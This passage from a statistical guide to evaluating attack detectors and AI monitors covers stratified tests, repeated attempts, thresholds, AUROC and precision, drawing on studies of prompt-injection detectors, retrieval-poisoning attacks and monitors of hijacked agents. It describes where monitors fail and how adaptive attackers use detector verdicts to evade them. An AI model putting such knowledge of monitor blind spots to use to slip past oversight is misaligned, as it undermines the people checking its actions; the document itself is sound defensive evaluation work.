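| Family C | 100 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| Family D | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pooled | 200 | 55 | 44 | 15 | 12.1 |

The detector flags fewer successful attacks than expected within each family, but more than expected in the pooled table. This happens because this time the attack family that succeeds more often is also flagged more often.

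The usual solution is stratification, which means comparing successes with failures inside each family before combining the results. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this in three steps. First, it calculates *E* separately for each family, along with the variance of the count under independence:

*V* = *F* × (*N* − *F*) × *S* × (*N* − *S*) / (*N*² × (*N* − 1))

*N*, *S* and *F* are the numbers of attempts, successes and flags in each family. The test adds up the observed counts, the expected counts and the variances over all families. It then divides the difference between the observed and expected totals by the square root of the total variance, usually after moving the difference 0.5 closer to zero.

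For families A and B, the observed and expected totals are both 2, so the test finds no difference. For C and D, the observed total is 15, the expected total is 20.2 and the total variance is 6.24. The result is 4.7/2.5, or about 1.9 standard deviations below expectation, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. Combining the families in the same way gives an odds ratio of 0.42, while the pooled table gives 1.5 (all calculated).

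Stratifying can show that an evaluation contains less information than it seemed to. The pooled *E* for families A and B is 6.05, which looks like enough for a test. The stratified total is only 2, and an exact stratified test would give a p-value of 0.08 even if the detector had missed every success in both families (calculated). Evaluators should therefore calculate *E* for each family and use the sum to decide whether they have enough attempts.

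In Yang's data, stratifying by the collection the actions came from reversed the direction of two associations. Under the primary definition, the odds ratio between the rules' misses and Claude Opus's rose from 0.86 pooled to 2.18 stratified. For Claude Sonnet, it rose from 0.72 to 1.74. None of these results is significant, but they show how much the estimate can depend on pooling. The associations between pairs of judges were much stronger and barely changed. For Opus and Sonnet, the odds ratio was 48 pooled and 43 stratified.

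A single combined odds ratio makes sense only if the odds ratios are roughly similar across families. If successful attacks tend to evade the detector in one family and to be flagged in another, the two patterns can cancel out. Yang checked for such differences with the Breslow–Day test and found evidence of them in one of the ten pairs, so the combined figure for that pair was not usable. The test can easily miss real differences when there are few flags, so evaluators should also publish each family's table, but interpret it cautiously. Han treated groups of 20 runs as descriptive only, because with groups that small, only differences of about 43 percentage points or more could be reliably detected.

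Evaluators can also pool different groups without knowing it. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, the provider supplied the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions from one collection but 32% of those from another. An attack evaluation of a hosted model could similarly combine attempts on two versions, so evaluators should log which version answered each call.

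### When the pooled result still matters

In the first example, the pooled result still matters to a defender even though the association disappears within families. Of the 55 successful attacks, 50 came from family B, and the detector flagged only 2% of the attacks in that family. An attacker who learns this will use family B. The pooled table correctly shows that the attacks most likely to work are of a kind the detector rarely flags. The only mistake would be to infer that successful attacks are harder to detect than failed attacks of the same kind. The practical response is to improve the detector on family B.

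How to group the attacks therefore depends on the question. If Gupta and Tembey are right about blatant injections, grouping attacks by blatancy might remove the association between success and flagging. Successful attacks would still evade the detector, and blatancy would explain why. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' results describe evasion overall before adjusting for template, and evasion within templates after adjusting.

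Grouping by difficulty is harder still, because it requires a measure of difficulty. Yang measured it by counting how many of the other checks missed each action. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess misses that pairs of judges shared, depending on which checks were included and how referrals were treated.

Medical researchers call a related problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test may detect most of the advanced cases of a disease but few of the early ones, so its measured sensitivity depends on which patients the researchers enrol. The same test may do well on hospital patients and much worse in a screening programme.

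Recall among successful attacks depends on the mix of attacks in the same way. In the first example, it is 2/55, or 3.6%. If the evaluators had made 1,000 attempts from family A and 100 from family B, with the same success and flagging rates, each family would have produced 50 successful attacks. The detector would have flagged 10 from family A and 1 from family B, so recall would have been 11%.

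Miss rates can differ widely between collections. Yang's rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections and 52.9% in a third, which covered areas such as cloud services that the rules weren't written for. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the first two collections and patched them using failures from the other, so both 6% figures come from actions the rules had been adjusted to catch.

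Evaluators can't easily tell which mix of attack families is realistic. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the prompts in the two collections resembled each other at least three times as much as they resembled the queries. But the queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the collections are to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. Until there is one, evaluators can report recall for each family and let operators weight the families by the attacks they expect to face.

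### Repeated attempts

Fisher's test treats every set of attempts as equally likely to be the flagged set. This assumption fails when many attempts are copies or variants of one attack, because a detector that flags one will probably flag the others.

Counting repeated runs of the same text as separate attempts can make the p-value much too small. Suppose evaluators write 20 attack texts and run each one 10 times, for 200 attempts. The detector reads only the text, so it gives all 10 runs the same verdict. Five texts succeed every time, and the detector flags four of the others. If the evaluators count attempts, they get 50 successes and 40 flags with no overlap, and the p-value is about 0.000002. The p-value rises to 0.28 if they count texts, with 5 successes and 4 flags among 20. The p-value of 0.28 is the right one, because the detector made only 20 separate decisions.

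Real attacks usually work on some runs and fail on others, so the results are hard to reduce to one row per text. Evaluators can instead shuffle the detector's verdicts among whole texts, keeping each text's runs together, and count the flagged successes after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with as few flagged successes as the real data, or fewer.

Variants are usually less alike than exact copies. The design effect estimates how much information they lose:

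design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of attempts in a group, and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent attempts. Kaur calculates that with groups of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the number of independent attempts is about 29% of the total.

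Grouping also makes zero flags more likely, so it raises the upper limit on recall. For 20 independent successes with no flags, the limit was 14%. If the successes came in four groups of five, and the detector always gave the same verdict within a group, there would be only four independent results and the limit would be 53% (calculated). Kezendirane's replication has this problem because a single script produced all 25 episodes. Zero flags in 25 episodes gives an interval of 0% to 13%, but the result is good evidence that Gemini misses that exploit and much weaker evidence about unfamiliar exploits in general, as Kezendirane acknowledges.

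Evaluators also need to say whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a test that Anthropic reported for Claude 2, with 328 prompts and five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave at least one response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This supports an estimate of the rate per prompt, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not a rate per response, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

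Adaptive attackers create stronger dependence because they choose each attempt based on the previous ones. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts by one expert count as one trial, and that an independent repetition must start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. By this standard, the 272,000 attempts in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed count as at most 464 independent trials, one per attacker. Counting one trial per campaign is probably too strict for a test of flagging, since attempts within a campaign can still provide some information about what the detector flags. But treating all the attempts as independent can greatly overstate the evidence.

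If attackers can see which attempts are flagged, they may drop those and keep changing the others until one succeeds. The early, flagged attempts will then count as failures, and the success will come from the unflagged ones. These attackers did evade the detector, but they used its verdicts to find an attack that would. The result therefore doesn't show that successful attacks would evade a detector whose verdicts were hidden.

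Many campaigns stop at the first success, which changes the mix of attempts. For example, if 50 campaigns use family A, where 5% of attempts work, and 50 use family B, where half do, reaching the first success takes an average of 20 attempts in A and 2 in B. That gives about 1,000 attempts from A and 100 from B, with 50 successes each. In this example, the detector flags 11% of all successes and 19% of all failures, with a calculated p-value of about 0.03, even though flagging is independent of success within each family. The difference arises because the detector flags attempts from A more often, and A contributes most of the failures but only half of the successes.

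Using one row per campaign can still mislead, because campaigns differ in length. Suppose the detector flags 5% of all attempts, regardless of success, and attackers give up after 20 attempts. A campaign that succeeds on its fourth attempt has a 19% chance of at least one flag, while one that fails 20 times has a 64% chance. Successful campaigns would seem better at evading detection, when they are just shorter.

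It is better to keep every attempt but resample whole campaigns. Evaluators draw campaigns at random with replacement until they have as many as they started with, keep all the attempts in each one, and recalculate the odds ratio. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval that reflects the dependence within campaigns. Kezendirane similarly resampled whole task scenarios 10,000 times and got an AUROC of 0.80 for Gemini, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.93. The method requires a reasonable number of campaigns and, like the ordinary bootstrap, fails when there are no flagged successes. It also corrects only the uncertainty, not the distortion from mixing easy and hard families.

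Evaluators can avoid mixing campaigns by treating each one as its own group in a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. If flagging and success are independent within a campaign that has 10 attempts, 2 flags and one success, there is a 20% chance that the successful attempt was flagged. Adding these chances over all campaigns gives the expected number of flagged successes. However, if campaigns stop at the first success, the success is always the last attempt. If attacks also become subtler over the campaign, success itself will appear to reduce flagging. Evaluators can separate the effect of success from that of increasing subtlety by continuing every campaign for a fixed number of attempts, even after it succeeds.

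## Measuring how good the detector is

An operator needs to know whether the detector can tell attacks from ordinary use, and whether a different threshold would catch more attacks. Fisher's test, which compares successful attacks with failed ones, can't answer either question, even in a well-planned evaluation of 200 attacks. Its two-by-two table contains no harmless inputs, and it records whether the detector flagged each attack but not the score.

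### Harmless inputs, scores and thresholds

Harmless test inputs should come from the setting where the detector will run. Besides the three small classifiers, Biswas tested Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge, asking it whether each input contained a prompt injection. With the same 1% target as the classifiers, the judge flagged 0.1% of harmless emails and tables but 8.8% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak collection.

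*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) looks at thresholds that developers keep after updating a model. It divides the achieved false-positive rate by the target and counts a doubling or halving as damage. For Biswas's judge, this ratio is 0.1 on the documents and 8.8 on the jailbreak collection.

Evaluators who set the threshold themselves need two separate sets of harmless inputs, one to choose the threshold and one to measure false positives. A threshold chosen to flag 1% of one set will flag about 1% of that set however bad the detector is. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) set their thresholds on 500 clean queries and measured false positives on another 200.

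Scores are easy to keep, as long as evaluators log them for every input, including the unflagged ones. For a language model that answers yes or no, Biswas took the score from the probability the model assigned to "Yes" against "No" as its next word. Asking a model to state its confidence gives a coarser score. One judge in Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) used only 11 different confidence values in 400 verdicts. Some commercial detectors return only a verdict, which leaves evaluators with only the table to work from.

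If evaluators save the detector's scores, they can recalculate the flags at any threshold without making new attempts. Each threshold gives a false-positive rate and a recall, and the AUROC summarises the detector's ranking over all thresholds.

### Threshold failure and ranking failure

A detector can miss most attacks because its threshold is too high or because its scores don't separate attacks from harmless inputs. Biswas's results include both. The table covers the 150 injections meant to change the form of a model's output. The last column gives the miss rate after he reset the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless emails and tables.

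| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC | Missed after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 | not reported |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 | 100% |

ProtectAI-v2 flagged a smaller share of the attacks (30.7%) than of the harmless documents, though it would look better than the judge to someone who saw only the first column. A random attack also usually got a lower score than a random harmless document. Because of this ranking failure, lowering the threshold would add more false alarms than catches, and raising it enough to reach a tolerable false-positive rate would lose nearly every attack.

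The judge usually ranked attacks above harmless documents. Its threshold came from a different kind of prompt and was so high for these documents that the judge flagged only a tenth as many harmless inputs as Biswas had intended. He calls this purely a failure of the threshold.

The threshold was clearly wrong, but correcting it might not make the judge good. Biswas doesn't report the judge's miss rate at a corrected threshold, and it can't be derived from the AUROC of 0.909 alone. If the scores of attacks and harmless documents both followed normal distributions with the same spread, the judge would catch about 33% of attacks at the intended 1% false-positive rate and 60% at 5%. In the worst case consistent with the published figures, recall would stay at 19.5% until the false-positive rate passed 11% (all calculated).

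*Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same comparison with normal distributions for jailbreak detectors. For several families of attack with a high AUROC, recall at the chosen threshold was well below what normal distributions would give. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of only 64% at a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate. At the threshold for a 10% rate, recall was 74%, below the study's preset requirement of 80%.

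Sometimes a detector misses attacks mostly because its threshold is too high. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector on attempts to make a model grant access without the right code. The AUROC was 0.953, but at the default threshold of 0.5 the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.095. The median score of a successful hijack was 0.40, so a threshold of 0.40 would have caught half of them.

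Evaluators should therefore report recall at one or more low false-positive rates alongside the AUROC. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes how this became common in privacy research. Some methods for guessing whether a record was in a model's training data scored well on average accuracy but identified no training records at realistic thresholds.

### A detector that no threshold could rescue

Dahal and Xiong studied systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from a large collection. An attacker adds false passages to the collection to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. Six detectors checked the retrieved passages for unusual patterns, and the system declined to answer if a detector flagged them. The best two measured how much the passages' retrieval scores differed.

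The system retrieved five passages per question. This table shows the results on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a public question set, where a success means that the undefended answer contained the attacker's target text:

| False passages per question | Successes flagged by the best two, 1% false-positive setting | Most flagged by any detector, 20% setting | AUROC of the best two |
|---|---|---|---|
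| 1 | 59 of 60 each | 60 of 60 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0 of 96 each | 4 of 96 | 0.46 |

With five false passages, the attacker had supplied everything the system retrieved. Detection probably collapsed because there was no genuine passage left for the false ones to stand out from. Even at a setting meant to flag 20% of clean queries, no detector flagged more than about 4% of the successful attacks. A lower threshold would mostly have stopped the system from answering ordinary questions.

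Both rows used the same detectors, thresholds and questions. A ranking failure therefore depends on both the detector and the attack. Evaluators who had tested only one false passage would have called both detectors nearly perfect.

A third detector, based on the lowest retrieval score, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five false passages. It rated every poisoned set of passages as less suspicious than every clean set, so reversing the rule would have separated them perfectly. Dahal and Xiong kept the original direction because reversing it after seeing the attack would have tuned the detector on the same attack used to test it. Evaluators who find an AUROC well below 0.5 can try the reversed rule, but they need new attacks to test it.

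Counting an attack as successful whenever the answer contains the target text overstates success, because an answer may mention the target only to reject it. A language-model judge classified 77 of the 100 answers as endorsing the target and 10 as uncertain. A stricter count can't improve the main result for the two best detectors, because they flagged none of the 96 successes found by text matching.

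### Matched clean runs

Recall can be fairly high even for a judge that can't detect anything. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests, and planted one fault at a time in correct runs. In one, the agent pays a refund without checking eligibility. These faults are mistakes rather than attacks, but the same measurement works for both. Each faulty run has a matched clean run, which is the correct run it was made from.

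One judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types leave that reply unchanged, so the judge received identical text for the faulty and clean runs. Its recall on these four types still ranged from 34% to 76%.

On clean runs, the judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in three other scenarios. Its recall was highest on the two types of fault that Mohammadi could plant only in refunds, because it tended to flag refunds whether or not they contained a fault.

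Mohammadi recommends reporting paired discrimination, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their matched clean runs. The judge that read only the reply had a paired discrimination of zero on all four types. When Mohammadi later repeated the test with the same model on newer software, recall on these types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

The same model did much better when it could read every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99% of all faults, but also every clean run.

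Pairing can even reverse a comparison. In another type of fault, the agent adds an invented promise to its reply. The reply-only judge flagged 50% of these and the step-checking judge 18%, but their paired discrimination was 16 and 18 percentage points. Nearly all of the first judge's apparent advantage came from its habit of flagging correct replies. (Mohammadi used only four invented promises, so the rates themselves may not generalise.)

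For attacks, the matched inputs can be the clean copies of web pages that Chen and colleagues used or the harmless requests that Luo and colleagues put in jailbreak templates.

The usual test for matched pairs is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs where the detector flagged one input and not the other. If the detector can't tell attacks from clean copies, the flag in such a pair is equally likely to be on either. Suppose each of the 200 attacks in the running example had a clean copy and the detector flagged none of the copies. The test would then use only 4 pairs, each with the flag on the attack. The one-sided p-value would be 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so four flags are too few for this test as well.

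### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. It depends on how common attacks are, so a test set that is half attacks can give a far higher precision than the detector would have in use.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the test sets that also contained normal records, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested their own detectors, including a simple statistical model with an AUROC of 0.879. At the chosen threshold, this model flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of the others.

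Now suppose that 2% of 1,000 sessions are attacked:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 20 | 20 × 0.771 = 15.4 |
| Not attacked | 980 | 980 × 0.192 = 188.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 203.6 |

Precision is 15.4/203.6, or 7.6%, which means about 12 false alarms for each real one. On the researchers' test set, where half the sessions were attacks, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of about 80% (calculated). In symbols, with *π* for the share of sessions that are attacked:

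precision = *π* × recall / (*π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate)

The choice of harmless inputs affects precision about as much as the share of attacks does. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state which harmless inputs they used to calculate each precision figure.

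A detector that flags very few attacks can still have useful precision. Suppose again that the detector in the running example flags either 1 or 20 of 1,000 harmless inputs. At a 2% attack rate, about 29% of its flags would be actual attacks at the lower false-positive rate and only 2% at the higher one (both calculated).

### Testing for selective evasion with scores

Scores also help evaluators check for selective evasion, because every attempt has a score even if almost none has a flag. In the running example, evaluators can calculate an AUROC for the 20 successes against the 180 failures, as Luo and colleagues did for their filter. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank-based test, gives a p-value.

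If scores are unrelated to success, this AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a value below about 0.39 would be significant at the one-sided 5% level. If the true value were 0.30, the test would detect the difference about 92% of the time. Fisher's test on the 4 flags could never have detected it. To detect a halved flag rate among successes with 80% power, evaluators would need about 850 attempts if they compared scores, instead of about 10,000 if they compared flags (all calculated).

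The last two figures assume that the scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread. More generally, using the AUROC this way assumes that a difference across the whole range of scores also exists near the top, where the threshold is, and it may not. Successes could score lower on average and still produce their share of the highest scores. The two groups could also differ only among the top 2% of scores, which would barely change the AUROC. A low AUROC is good evidence that the detector ranks successful attacks lower, but it doesn't prove that the detector flags them less often at the operator's threshold.

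A rank test has little power if the detector gives almost every attempt the same score, because most comparisons between a success and a failure are then ties. Mixing attack families or counting repeated attempts as independent distorts a rank test just as it distorts Fisher's test.

To measure how well the detector catches successful attacks, evaluators need to compare them with harmless inputs, because comparing them with failed attacks can't show this. They also need separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, as Gupta and Tembey used. In their tests on Gemma, J-Lens, a method that looks for attack-related concepts in a model's internal activity, had an AUROC of 0.788 for failed attacks but 0.519 for successful ones, barely better than guessing. A method adapted from research on how models confuse the roles of user and document did better on successful attacks (0.802) than on failed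 ones (0.757).

Evaluators can also lower the threshold and repeat Fisher's test on the larger number of flags. With 50 flags in the running example, *E* would be 5 and the smallest possible p-value about 0.002. For the filter that blocked mostly failing attacks, this pattern appeared only at the looser settings. This approach assumes that flags at the lower threshold follow the same pattern as flags at the one in use. Evaluators should choose the extra thresholds before seeing which attacks succeeded, and report the false-positive rate at each.

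Collecting more successes at the original threshold avoids assumptions about scores and answers the operator's question directly, but it usually takes the most effort. It still assumes that the new attempts come from the same mix of attacks as the old ones and that neither the detector nor the target model has changed.

### A completed report

A useful report gives the flag rate separately for successes, failures and harmless inputs. Abbasi and colleagues provide all three for AlignmentCheck, a published monitor in which a language model checks whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it on recorded agent sessions with two different models:

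| Model running the monitor | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 6.3% | 3.8% |

Like Rassul and Rashid's trap-based detector, this monitor watches what the agent does, and it flags successful attacks far more often than failed ones. The Llama version flagged failed attacks only slightly more often than harmless sessions. The size of the difference in flag rates between successful and failed attacks is less certain, because one target model contributed 81% of the successful attacks.

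There seems to be no standard format for such a report. The one below contains what readers need to repeat the calculations. It is filled in for the running example and assumes that the detector only logged its verdicts. The intervals are two-sided 95% intervals and treat the attempts as independent.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One attack attempt; 200 in total |
| Success | The attempt achieved its stated harmful goal; the judges did not see the detector's verdicts |
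| Flag | A positive verdict at the operator's threshold, logged without blocking |
| Flagged successes | 0 |
| Unflagged successes | 20 |
| Flagged failures | 4 |
| Unflagged failures | 176 |
| Flag rate among successes | 0/20 = 0% (0% to 16.8%) |
| Flag rate among failures | 4/180 = 2.2% (0.6% to 5.6%) |
| Flag rate among harmless inputs | **Missing: the evaluators tested only attacks** |
| Expected flagged successes (*E*) | 0.4 |
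| Smallest attainable p-value for selective evasion | 0.65 (Fisher's exact test, one-sided) |
| Observed p-value | 0.65 |
| Odds ratio | 0 (exact interval 0 to about 14) |

To fill in the missing entry, the evaluators would have to run the detector at the same threshold on harmless inputs from the same setting. A sample of 100 would be too small, because even if the detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, which is above its 2% flag rate on attacks. Even with no flags, the evaluators would need at least 222 harmless inputs for Fisher's test to show that the detector flags attacks more often than harmless inputs (calculated, one-sided).
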